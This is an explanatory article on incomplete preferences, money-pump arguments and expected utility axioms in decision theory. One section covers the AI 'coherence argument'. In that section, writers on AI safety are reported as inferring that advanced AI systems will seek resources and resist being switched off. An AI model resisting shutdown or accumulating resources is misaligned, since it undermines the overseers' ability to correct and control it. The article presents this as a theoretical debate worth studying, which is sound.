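# Incomplete preferences and money pumps in decision theory, and their use in debates about AI coherence

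## What are incomplete preferences, and what is a money pump?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act, should choose given what it wants and believes. Its basic notion is preference, a comparison between two options. The standard theory assumes that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one pair of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

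Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether incomplete preferences are a fault in an agent. Their best-known way to show that a pattern of preferences is faulty is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Since about 2007, money pumps have also appeared in arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave, mostly with little connection to the older literature.

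### Preference, indifference and the gap

The other preference relations can all be defined from one relation, X ≿ Y, which means "X is at least as preferred as Y". For any two options X and Y, X ≿ Y either holds or doesn't, and so does Y ≿ X, which gives four possible combinations.

| Is X ≿ Y? | Is Y ≿ X? | Relation | Symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
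| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Preferences are incomplete when at least one pair of options falls in the bottom row. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses these definitions in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the money-pump method.

How natural a preferential gap seems depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice behaviour, and on that view there are no gaps, because an agent facing two options always does something. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can lack such a judgement. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Someone who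 has never compared living in Lisbon with living in Oslo therefore need not have a gap. They have one if, on comparing the two, they would rank neither city at least as high as the other.

Indifference and a gap can be hard to tell apart, because in both cases the agent has no preference to act on. Gustafsson points out that if we took an agent who fits the standard theory perfectly and relabelled each of its indifferences as a gap, it would be no easier to exploit. The distinction therefore needs some practical content, and he finds it in how the agent's preferences respond when one of the options gets slightly worse.

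X− is a souring of X if it is worse than X in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening, X+, is better in one such respect and otherwise the same. Suppose someone is indifferent between two envelopes because each holds £50. If you take £1 out of the first, they will prefer the second. Any souring or sweetening of one option breaks indifference in this way, but a gap survives at least some of these changes. If X ∥ Y, then at least one of them can be soured in some way without closing the gap. Gustafsson treats this as a stipulation about how to use the word "gap", so if the smallest souring would create a preference, he counts the case as indifference.

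The test can also identify preferential gaps from behaviour, without relying on judgements. Suppose an agent will choose either A or B, and will still choose either after A is made slightly worse, but never chooses the worse version of A when the original is available. The agent is not behaving as if it were indifferent between A and B.

### A law career and a clarinet career

Most of this literature uses some form of an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it, a person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. They don't seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Raz was writing about how good the careers are, but a person's preferences can follow the same pattern.

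Suppose the person scores the law career (A) and the clarinet career (B) on two scales, perhaps one for security and one for music, and has no way of weighing one scale against the other. Souring either career, say by adding a slightly longer commute, lowers both of its scores by 1.

| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (law) | 10 | 0 |
| A− (law, soured) | 9 | −1 |
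| B (clarinet) | 0 | 10 |
| B− (clarinet, soured) | −1 | 9 |

The rule is that X ≿ Y only when X scores at least as high as Y on both rankings. A scores higher than A− on both (10 against 9, and 0 against −1), so A ≻ A−, and likewise B ≻ B−. The first ranking favours law and the second favours the clarinet, so A ∥ B. The rankings still disagree about A− and B (9 against 0, and −1 against 10), so A− ∥ B, and about A and B− (10 against −1, and 0 against 9), so A ∥ B−. Souring either option lowers its scores but doesn't create a preference between it and the other.

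Enough sourings will end the gap. After nine, law scores 1 on the first ranking and −9 on the second, so the first ranking still puts it one point ahead of the clarinet. The tenth brings the two level at 0 on the first ranking, while the second heavily favors the clarinet, so the person now prefers the clarinet (B). A gap therefore survives small changes but not large ones, which fits how people talk about hard choices.

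The preferences here are incomplete because the person refuses to weigh the two rankings against each other. Someone who averaged the same two columns of scores would give A and B 5 each and A− and B− 4 each. That person would be indifferent between the careers, and souring either one would make them prefer the other.

Incomplete preferences are commonly modelled as the agreement among several complete rankings. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz uses two rankings that order A, A− and B just as these do. More generally, decision theorists use a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

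### The four axioms of expected utility theory

Most choices carry some risk, so decision theorists apply preference to prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory is the claim that rational preferences over prospects follow the probability-weighted average of a single utility function u, which gives each outcome a number:

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o)

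Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and the sums run over all the outcomes.

Assuming the formula outright would make the theory hard to defend, so its defenders start from four conditions on preferences, called axioms. The versions below are Gustafsson's. In them, XpZ stands for the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, and p and q are always strictly between 0 and 1.

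- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other, so there are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Preferences carry over along a chain.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both sides leaves the preference as it was. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
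- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. No outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering. This can sound wrong when Z is death and X is ten dollars, but people do cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

All four axioms have critics. For instance, many people violate independence when choosing between lotteries in a pair of problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

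Transitivity explains why souring must break indifference. Suppose A ∼ B and A ≻ A−. Then B ≿ A and A ≿ A−, so B ≿ A−. If A− ≿ B also held, then with B ≿ A it would imply A− ≿ A, which contradicts A ≻ A−. So the agent strictly prefers B to A−. No such argument works for gaps, because they aren't transitive. In the career example, A− ∥ B and B ∥ A, yet A ≻ A−.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented the theorem that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they rank options by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

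The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on decision theory uses an example to show how preferences can be given numerical utilities. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and the odds are varied until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

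The method needs a point of indifference, and incomplete preferences may not have one. Suppose a traveller uses two rankings, as in the career example, and each ranking scores a lottery by its average. Both put Cardiff at 10 and Amsterdam at 0, but one puts Bangkok at 7 and the other at 3. For any chance of Cardiff between 3/10 and 7/10, the traveller has a gap between the lottery and Bangkok. Bangkok therefore has two utilities, 0.7 on one ranking and 0.3 on the other. No better measurement could replace them with a single utility, because an agent whose preferences follow one utility function can't have a gap. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other.

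### A three-trade money pump

The theorem connects the axioms to the formula but gives no reason to obey the axioms. Money pumps are meant to supply that reason. They were first used against cyclic preferences, which are more obviously odd than incomplete ones.

The oldest example, which Gustafsson retells, comes from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A university offers somebody a full professorship at $5,000. Two other posts are possible, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two posts are one rank apart, this person goes for the prestige. When they are two ranks apart, the extra $1,000 wins. So the preferences run in a circle:

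Full ≻ Associate ≻ Assistant ≻ Full

The dean, who expects a bribe for each favour, gives the candidate the full professorship and then offers to swap it for the assistant post. The candidate prefers the assistant post and pays $20 for the swap. The dean then offers the associate post, which the candidate prefers to the assistant post, for another $20. Finally, the dean offers the full professorship, which the candidate prefers to the associate post, for a third $20. The candidate now has the original post and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

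The argument needs only one payment. Suppose the first two swaps are free and the last leads to Full−, the full professorship minus a small fee. The candidate will accept as long as Full ≻ Full− ≻ Associate, which only requires that they prefer Full to Associate by any margin. They end with Full− when they could have kept Full by refusing to trade.

A money-pump argument uses a story like this to argue that certain preferences are irrational. In Gustafsson's formulation, an otherwise rational agent with the suspect preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole set-up in advance. The agent must know the set-up because losing to a better-informed trader isn't evidence of irrationality. The payment can be money or anything else the agent cares about. The argument targets the structure of the preferences, so it doesn't matter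 whether anyone is likely to meet such a dean. The three-trade version doesn't meet this standard, because it works only on an agent who considers each offer by itself, and one who looks ahead can escape it.

Decision theorists draw such cases as trees. This is the version with one payment:

```
[1]--- up ---[2]--- up ---[3]--- up --- Full−
 |            |            |
down         down         down
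 |            |            |
Full      Assistant    Associate
```

Each square bracket is a choice node, where the agent decides whether to trade. Going up means accepting the trade, and going down means declining it and keeping what one has. At node 1 the agent holds Full and can trade it for Assistant. At node 2 it can trade Assistant for Associate, and at node 3 Associate for Full−. By convention, a circle marks a chance node, where the next step depends on luck, and each branch from it has a probability. The agent knows the whole tree from the start, and its preferences stay the same throughout. A plan is a choice for each node the agent could reach by following it. A tree may contain a money pump if one end point is a souring of another, but only if the agent's preferences would take it to the worse one. In this tree the plan "down at node 1" ends in Full and the plan "up every time"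 ends in Full−.

The dean's trick does not carry over directly to the person choosing between law and the clarinet. The candidate strictly preferred each of the dean's offers to what they already had. Someone who can swap A for B and then B for A− might well finish with A−, because neither swap gives them something they prefer less than what they hold. But they don't prefer either swap to keeping what they have. Whether the possibility of finishing with A− makes them irrational is much harder to say than it is for someone with cyclic preferences.

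### The coherence argument about AI

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, in what they call a coherence argument. Its first premise is that any agent whose choices can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable, over some series of choices, to lose something it values and gain nothing in return. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, since the losses are a form of incompetence and developers will work hard to make their systems competent. The conclusion is that these systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility, whether or not they contain anything like an explicit utility function. Many of these writers go on to infer that such systems will tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Completeness matters here because a single preferential gap is enough to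 rule out a utility function. If an agent with gaps can avoid every such loss, the first premise is false, and a system could be highly capable and safe from exploitation without being an expected-utility maximiser. Gustafsson's defences of the other axioms would also be undermined, because he assumes completeness in arguing for transitivity, both of these in arguing for independence, and all three in arguing for continuity.

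## Why would a rational agent have incomplete preferences?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness in their expected utility theorem, but they conceded that a more realistic theory might allow for someone who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

The economist Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. People violate all of the axioms in practice, but he could accept the others as standards for how one ought to choose, while completeness was hard to accept even in that role. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and may feel unable to give an honest answer. Others are too complex for intuition to settle. A person may also have rough preferences without having exact ones.

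In Aumann's example of a rough preference, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed. Presumably they like tea best and coffee least, so the lottery gets better as the chance of coffee falls. Expected utility theory requires an exact break-even point somewhere between a 25% and a 75% chance of coffee. If it were 50%, the person would have to prefer cocoa when the chance of coffee was 51%, and the lottery when it was 49%. The drinker is unwilling to fix the point so precisely, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires it. Gustafsson describes the drinker as having a preferential gap between the lottery and the cocoa over a range of probabilities. If the range runs from 40% to 60%, cutting the chance of coffee from 50% to 49% sweetens the lottery without making the drinker prefer it to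 the cocoa.

Unlike the choice between careers in law and clarinet, the choice between drinks involves no clash of values. The drinker can rank tea, cocoa and coffee, but has no exact sense of how much better tea is than cocoa, compared with how much better cocoa is than coffee.

In *Marginal Utility Matters*, Michael Mandler argues that economists lost their justification for assuming that preferences are complete. Nineteenth-century economists thought of goods as delivering amounts of pleasure, so a person could rank any two options by those amounts. Mid-twentieth-century economists dropped this psychological theory but kept the assumption of completeness.

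He also thinks indifference is too rare to explain how often people fail to rank their options. For example, a couple are choosing a film, and each tells the other to decide because they are indifferent. In the textbook model of two goods, the bundles a person finds exactly as good as a given bundle form a thin curve, and adding a little of either good moves the person off it. A person should therefore almost never find two films exactly equally good. Gaps would explain the couple's hesitation, since gaps can remain when the options change slightly. The couple may instead have slight preferences that they don't think are worth working out, but that explanation is less convincing for careers, which people agonise over for months.

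### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for gaps involves making one option slightly better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers know it mainly as an argument about value, partly through Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under Raz's test, which he called the mark of incommensurability, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is or could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

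Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), set out the argument in three premises, where A+ is an improved version of A:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose A and B were equally good. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so by premise 2, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. Andersson and Herlitz's example compares a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul. If neither trip is better, a nicer meal on the flight to Reykjavik doesn't make the Iceland trip better than the one to Seoul.

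The conclusion follows if betterness carries over along a chain of comparisons, so the argument depends on whether any real case satisfies all three premises. Premises 1 and 3 are harder to establish than they look, because being unable to tell which option is better isn't enough to show that neither is.

The version for preferences replaces "better than" with "preferred to". This makes the premises easier to establish, since people have some authority about what they prefer. But it also weakens the conclusion, which is now only that a person with these attitudes and transitive preferences has a preferential gap. A defender of completeness can accept this and still insist that the person ought not to have the gap.

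### Incommensurable values and incomplete preferences

Incommensurability concerns how good two options are, while a preferential gap concerns someone's attitudes toward them, so either can occur without the other. A person may be certain that they prefer a career as a clarinettist to another career, even though the two are incommensurable. Someone else may fail to rank two pension plans, and so have a preferential gap, even though one plan is plainly better.

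Wlodek Rabinowicz connects value and preference through a fitting-attitudes account, which explains value by the attitudes it is rational to have. X is better than Y if rationality requires one to prefer X. The two are "on a par" if rationality permits preferring X and also permits preferring Y. Each value relation corresponds to a set of permissible attitudes, drawn from the four preference relations. At least one attitude must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. Rabinowicz presents these as logical possibilities, and other considerations may rule some out.

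On this account, gaps in value don't automatically justify gaps in preference. If law and the clarinet are on a par, a defender of completeness can say that you may rank them however you like but must still rank them. Answering this requires a reason to think that not ranking the options is sometimes permissible, or even required.

Raz proposed such a reason, using the example that people are typically indignant if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thought that refusing to treat companionship and money as comparable is part of having that kind of relationship, so a person who ranked them would lose the ability to have it. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which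 social conventions a person takes part in. This is less of a problem if the claim is about what a particular spouse has reason to prefer than if it is about value in general. Another difficulty is that a spouse who turns down every offer behaves just like someone who strongly prefers companionship.

### Choice without known probabilities

Gaps in preferences can also come from beliefs. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), made the distinction precise by dropping completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Bewley's decision-maker may have a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them.

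Suppose you can take a bet that pays £100 if a new business succeeds and costs you £80 if it fails. Your evidence supports any chance of success from 30% to 60%, and you value money in proportion to its amount. At 30% the bet loses £26 on average, and at 60% it gains £28. You therefore have no preference between taking the bet and leaving it. You also have no preference about the opposite bet, which gains £26 on average at 30% and loses £28 at 60%. Someone with a single probability would want one of the two bets unless that probability was exactly 4/9.

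Such a person still has to act, so Bewley added an assumption of inertia, on which people give up the status quo only for something they prefer to it. You therefore keep the bet if you already hold it and decline it if you don't. *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the later published version, relates the theory to Knight's account of profit, in which the entrepreneur's role is to make investments with uncertain outcomes.

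Savage's theory is the usual basis for the objection that you should settle on a best-guess probability and act on it, but it can't show that you must. Cailloux and Destercke point out in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017) that Savage derives both utilities and probabilities from axioms about preference, the first of which is that every pair of acts is comparable. Someone who doubts completeness has no reason to grant that axiom.

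More evidence about the business would narrow the range of probabilities and might close the gap, but it is less clear what evidence could help the person choosing between law and the clarinet.

### Rival readings of the hard cases

Philosophers disagree about whether that choice involves a gap. Some reject a premise of the small-improvement argument, while others accept its conclusion but deny that the options are incomparable.

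Chang accepts the conclusion. She thinks that two things can be on a par, which is a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equally good. She argues that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that their fields were too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a sequence of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the next sculptor up is comparable with Mozart too, and so on back to Michelangelo.

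Chang's argument depends on the principle about small differences, which the two-ranking model of the careers violates. In that model, the clarinet was preferred to law after ten sourings, but after nine there was a gap, so undoing one small souring removed the preference. Anyone who finds the model sensible has a reason to reject Chang's argument, although Chang would presumably say that options with a gap between them in the model are on a par. This disagreement matters little for completeness, because if a person's attitude to two options is a preference analogue of parity, neither option is at least as preferred as the other, and the axiom still fails. Parity also faces money-pump objections, including one by the philosopher Martin Peterson.

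John Broome explains the hard cases by vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. Law is better than the other career, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Premise 1 is then not true, because we can say only that neither career is determinately better. This explanation adds few assumptions, since we already accept that many words are vague.

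Broome also argues that if "better" is vague, there is no incommensurability. We can compare the clarinet career with a series of legal careers, each slightly better than the last, where the clarinet career is clearly better than the first and clearly worse than the final one. If the careers were incommensurable, there would be a range in the middle where it is false that either is better. Because "better" is vague, the boundaries of that range should be vague too. Near the upper boundary, it would be false that the clarinet career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is. Broome's collapsing principle rules this out. Under this principle, if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. The range would therefore need sharp boundaries, so Broome concludes that in the middle it is vague which career is better, rather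 than false that either is.

Many philosophers reject the collapsing principle, and several have published counterexamples to it. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), also doubts Broome's conclusion. He adds vagueness to a formal model of value relations that already allows several types of incommensurability, so vagueness and incommensurability can coexist.

Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that values are clumpy, meaning that they sort things into broad classes, much as letter grades sort essays, and everything in a class is equally good. Law, law with slightly better pay, and the clarinet all fall into one class. This removes the puzzle, but only by rejecting premise 2, because the better-paid legal career is then no better than the original by the standard used to compare careers. That is hard to apply to preferences, since almost anyone would prefer the same job with more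 pay.

Finally, one option may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, without our being able to tell. Donald Regan explains some of the hard cases this way. Andersson and Herlitz reply that the difficulty doesn't seem to be missing knowledge, since consulting friends or experts wouldn't settle whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist. Ignorance alone also doesn't explain why small improvements make no difference. Someone who is unsure how good two careers are, but has definite probabilities, can calculate an expected value for each. If the values were equal, a small pay rise would break the tie. Ignorance can make small improvements irrelevant only for someone without definite probabilities, and that person already has the kind of gap that Bewley described.

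### Incomplete or merely indeterminate

The vague reading can apply to preferences as well as to value. Someone torn between law and the clarinet may have a preferential gap. Or their preferences may be complete but indeterminate, so that one career is at least as preferred as the other but there is no fact about which. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate.

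The definitions suggest why. Suppose someone violates transitivity, so that A ≿ B and B ≿ C, but not A ≿ C. If their preferences must be complete, they prefer C to A, which gives a cycle:

A ≿ B ≿ C ≻ A

Someone who prefers C to A will pay a little to exchange A for C, and a trader can use that payment in a money pump. But if preferences can have gaps, the failure of A ≿ C may only mean that A ∥ C, in which case the person has no preference that would make them pay for the exchange. Indeterminate preferences don't avoid the pump in this way, because every way of resolving the indeterminate comparisons gives complete preferences, so any violation of transitivity that remains contains a cycle.

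The distinction also affects how we judge someone who swaps A for B, and then B for A−. Suppose it is indeterminate whether they prefer both A and A− to B, or B to both. If they prefer B, the second swap was a mistake, and if they prefer A and A−, the first one was. So they certainly made a mistake, although there is no fact about which swap it was. If their preferences are instead incomplete, it is an open question whether they made any mistake.

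A defender of completeness can therefore invoke indeterminacy and agree that some choices are hard, and that a pay rise doesn't settle them, without admitting any exception to the axiom. But this description needs support, because we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a hidden ranking that is partly indeterminate or no ranking.

### The case for completeness

The most familiar defence of completeness is that people have to choose anyway, and that their choices reveal what they prefer.

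Mandler replies that choices made without a preference don't reveal one. Take a person with the preferences of the career example who always keeps what they have unless they prefer the alternative. As a clarinettist, they would turn down a slightly improved legal career. As a lawyer, they would accept that improvement to their current career, and they would also turn down the clarinet. If we read each of these choices as a preference, we get a cycle:

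clarinet ≻ improved law ≻ law ≻ clarinet

But the person's actual preferences contain no cycle. They prefer improved law to law and have a preferential gap between the clarinet and each of them. Forcing a choice produces "revealed preferences" that violate the classical axioms, even though the person follows a sensible rule.

Behaviour can also reveal a missing preference. Cailloux and Destercke describe a proposal by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, who count two options as incomparable for a person who will pay a small amount to postpone choosing between them. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, unless they expect to learn something by waiting.

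Cailloux and Destercke also argue that the evidence counts against completeness as a description of people's preferences. In one experiment they discuss, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked about two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up costing $750,000 a year and a partial one costing $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them directly, 48% chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in 12% of cases. The two procedures should agree if people have a settled ranking that they report accurately.

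Cailloux and Destercke treat such results as evidence of incomplete preferences because they define a preference as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant details change. On another definition, the same people have complete preferences that shift with the question. Neither interpretation shows that lacking a stable ranking is rational, and in many cases people might want to correct their answers.

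Another defence of completeness responds to the worry that no limited mind could hold an opinion about every possible pair of options. Gustafsson compares such a mind to a calculator, which uses a small procedure to work out each sum on request instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers. On his view, a preference is only a disposition to rank, so an agent can have complete preferences by having a similar procedure for ranking options. He notes that this fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's original idea, which required only that a person be able to state a preference between any two alternatives put before them.

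The reply answers Aumann's point about hypothetical choices, at least where an agent could work out an answer if the question came up, but it doesn't cover the cocoa drinker or the person choosing a career, who have compared their options and still have no ranking. Their situation is more like dividing by zero on a calculator, which gives an error, than like adding two numbers, which always has an answer. The calculator comparison shows that a finite mind could have complete preferences, but it leaves open whether an agent whose procedure sometimes gives no ranking is irrational.

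## Why did the first money pump fail, and what replaced it?

The dean's three trades don't work on a candidate who knows the whole series in advance and thinks ahead. Philosophers took more than forty years to find a money pump against cyclic preferences that works on such a candidate.

Let A be the full professorship, B the associate post and C the assistant post, so the candidate's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Let A− be the full professorship minus a fee small enough that the candidate still prefers A− to B.

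### The 1955 argument and Schick's objection

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) argued against cyclic preferences without relying on the payments. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Someone with cyclic preferences over three jobs can't make such a choice, because whichever job they take, they prefer another. The story of the dean comes only afterwards. The paper credits it to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, and it breaks off before the candidate, Mr. S., has made a third payment. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes meant to show someone paying for what they could have kept for free. That became the point of the story in the 1960s, and he traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

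In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who foresees where the trades lead can turn one down. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* quotes Schick's remark that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". The objection was influential, and by the time Rabinowicz wrote, the usual view was that a little foresight protects people with cyclic preferences from money pumps.

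Backward induction makes the objection precise. An agent who uses it predicts its choice at the last node, uses that prediction to choose at the node before, and so on back to the start. In the standard pump, the dean offers the candidate C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and stops as soon as the candidate declines an offer.

| Node | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
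| 3 | A− | B | accept |
| 2 | A−, because of the choice at node 3 | C | decline |
| 1 | C, because of the choice at node 2 | A | accept |

The candidate therefore swaps the full professorship for the assistant post and stops there. They have paid nothing, and they prefer this post to the one they started with.

The table assumes that the candidate prefers C to A−, which is natural for someone who prefers C even to A. But Rabinowicz points out that the pump fails without this assumption too. A candidate who preferred A− to C would foresee at node 1 that they would accept at nodes 2 and 3 and end up with A−. They would decline the first offer because they prefer A to A−. More generally, declining the first offer guarantees A, and an agent who correctly predicts its own choices will give up A only for something it prefers to A, so it can't finish with A−.

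This reasoning relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At node 3 the candidate compares A− with B and ignores that they could have kept A earlier. Advocates of resolute choice reject this principle. They think an agent can rationally keep to a plan against its later preferences, which gives them a different way to avoid money pumps.

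### Repeating the offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a version that it doesn't stop. In this version, a persistent exploiter repeats any offer that the agent declines. There are always three rounds, and the offer in each round depends on what the agent holds: C for A, B for C, or A− for B. The agent's final holding therefore depends only on how many offers it accepts.

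| Offers accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final holding | A | C | B | A− |

The agent prefers each of these holdings to the one on its left. In the last round it will accept the trade whatever it holds, since one more trade always gets it something it prefers. It can predict this in the second round, so it again chooses between one more trade and one fewer, and it accepts. In the first round it predicts that it will accept both later offers, so accepting now leads to three trades and A−, and declining leads to two trades and B. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts. It ends up paying for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Rabinowicz proves the same result for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees are never large enough to reverse a preference.

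The agent could keep A in the standard pump by refusing once, but here it must refuse three times, and it knows that it wouldn't refuse the third time.

### Trusting yourself after a mistake

The repeated-offers pump depends on predictions about what the agent would do after departing from backward induction. If backward induction is the correct theory of rational choice, an agent who declines the first offer has just chosen irrationally, and it is hard to see why it must still trust itself to choose rationally in the next two rounds. In the late 1980s, Ken Binmore and other writers on game theory raised this problem for backward induction in general.

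Gustafsson shows how the problem can stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would foolishly decline the other two and be left with C. It also expects that if it declined the first offer, it would sensibly accept the next two and finish with B. Since it prefers B to C, it declines, and it never pays. Given these expectations, accepting the first offer would be a mistake, so the agent expects to choose foolishly only after making a mistake. Ruling out these expectations would mean requiring an agent to trust its own rationality even after it has acted irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

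Rabinowicz thought that in a short pump, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could treat a past irrational choice as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this applies only to agents who start out confident. An agent who had irrationally declined two offers in a row might reasonably conclude that they were prone to such mistakes and so not expect to choose well in the third round.

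Dougherty's own pump avoids these predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting any one offer gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she has the same three pints as before and less money.

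This money pump works only for goods that come in units, and only if Jones's preferences don't depend on how many pints she already has. Dougherty regrets that it can't be extended to indivisible options. Nobody can hold one of each professorship, so it doesn't apply to Mr. S. It also assumes that Jones's choice about one offer doesn't affect her later choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that a choice made now could damage her later rationality, so that she perversely turns down trades she wants to make.

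### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler solution by reversing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for a fee. If the candidate declines, the dean offers B in exchange for A. If they decline again, the dean offers C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the meeting.

```
[1]-- decline --[2]-- decline --[3]-- decline -- A
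 |               |               |
accept          accept          accept
 |               |               |
 A−              B               C
```

At node 3, the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. Declining at node 2 therefore leads to C, so the candidate would take B, which they prefer to C. Declining at node 1 therefore leads to B. The candidate prefers A− to B, so they pay the fee. They could have kept A without paying by declining three times.

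The first offer is just a request for money, which would normally be absurd to agree to. The candidate agrees because they know that otherwise they would give up A at the next node.

At every node of this tree, the choice that backward induction prescribes ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating. For these problems they need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes that it can reach without an irrational choice. It may behave in any way at all after a mistake. They then argue by contradiction:

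1. Suppose it is rational to decline at node 1. The agent is then still rational at node 2.
2. Suppose it is also rational to decline at node 2. The agent at node 2 can then trust itself to be rational at node 3, where it would take C. But that means declining B in order to get C, although it prefers B to C. So it isn't rational to decline at node 2, and the agent would take B there.
3. The agent at node 1 can predict this. Declining at node 1 therefore means getting B instead of A−, although it prefers A− to B. So it isn't rational to decline at node 1 either.

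The rational choice is therefore to accept. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note that nothing rules out accepting as rational. It is plainly rational for an agent who expects to take B at node 2.

The same proof doesn't work for the repeated-offers pump, because the agent would have to know that accepting the first offer leads to A−, which depends on how it would behave in two more rounds. If accepting were a mistake, the agent might not behave rationally in those rounds. In the Upfront pump, accepting gives the agent A− immediately, so later irrational behavior can't change the result.

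Rabinowicz had come close to this in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). In that problem, an agent with cyclic preferences turns down the first of three trades and keeps A, when it could have had A+ by accepting all three. The problem is BI-terminating, but the agent only misses a gain, without paying anyone. Rabinowicz still believed that a pump that extracted a payment couldn't be BI-terminating, until the Upfront pump showed that it could.

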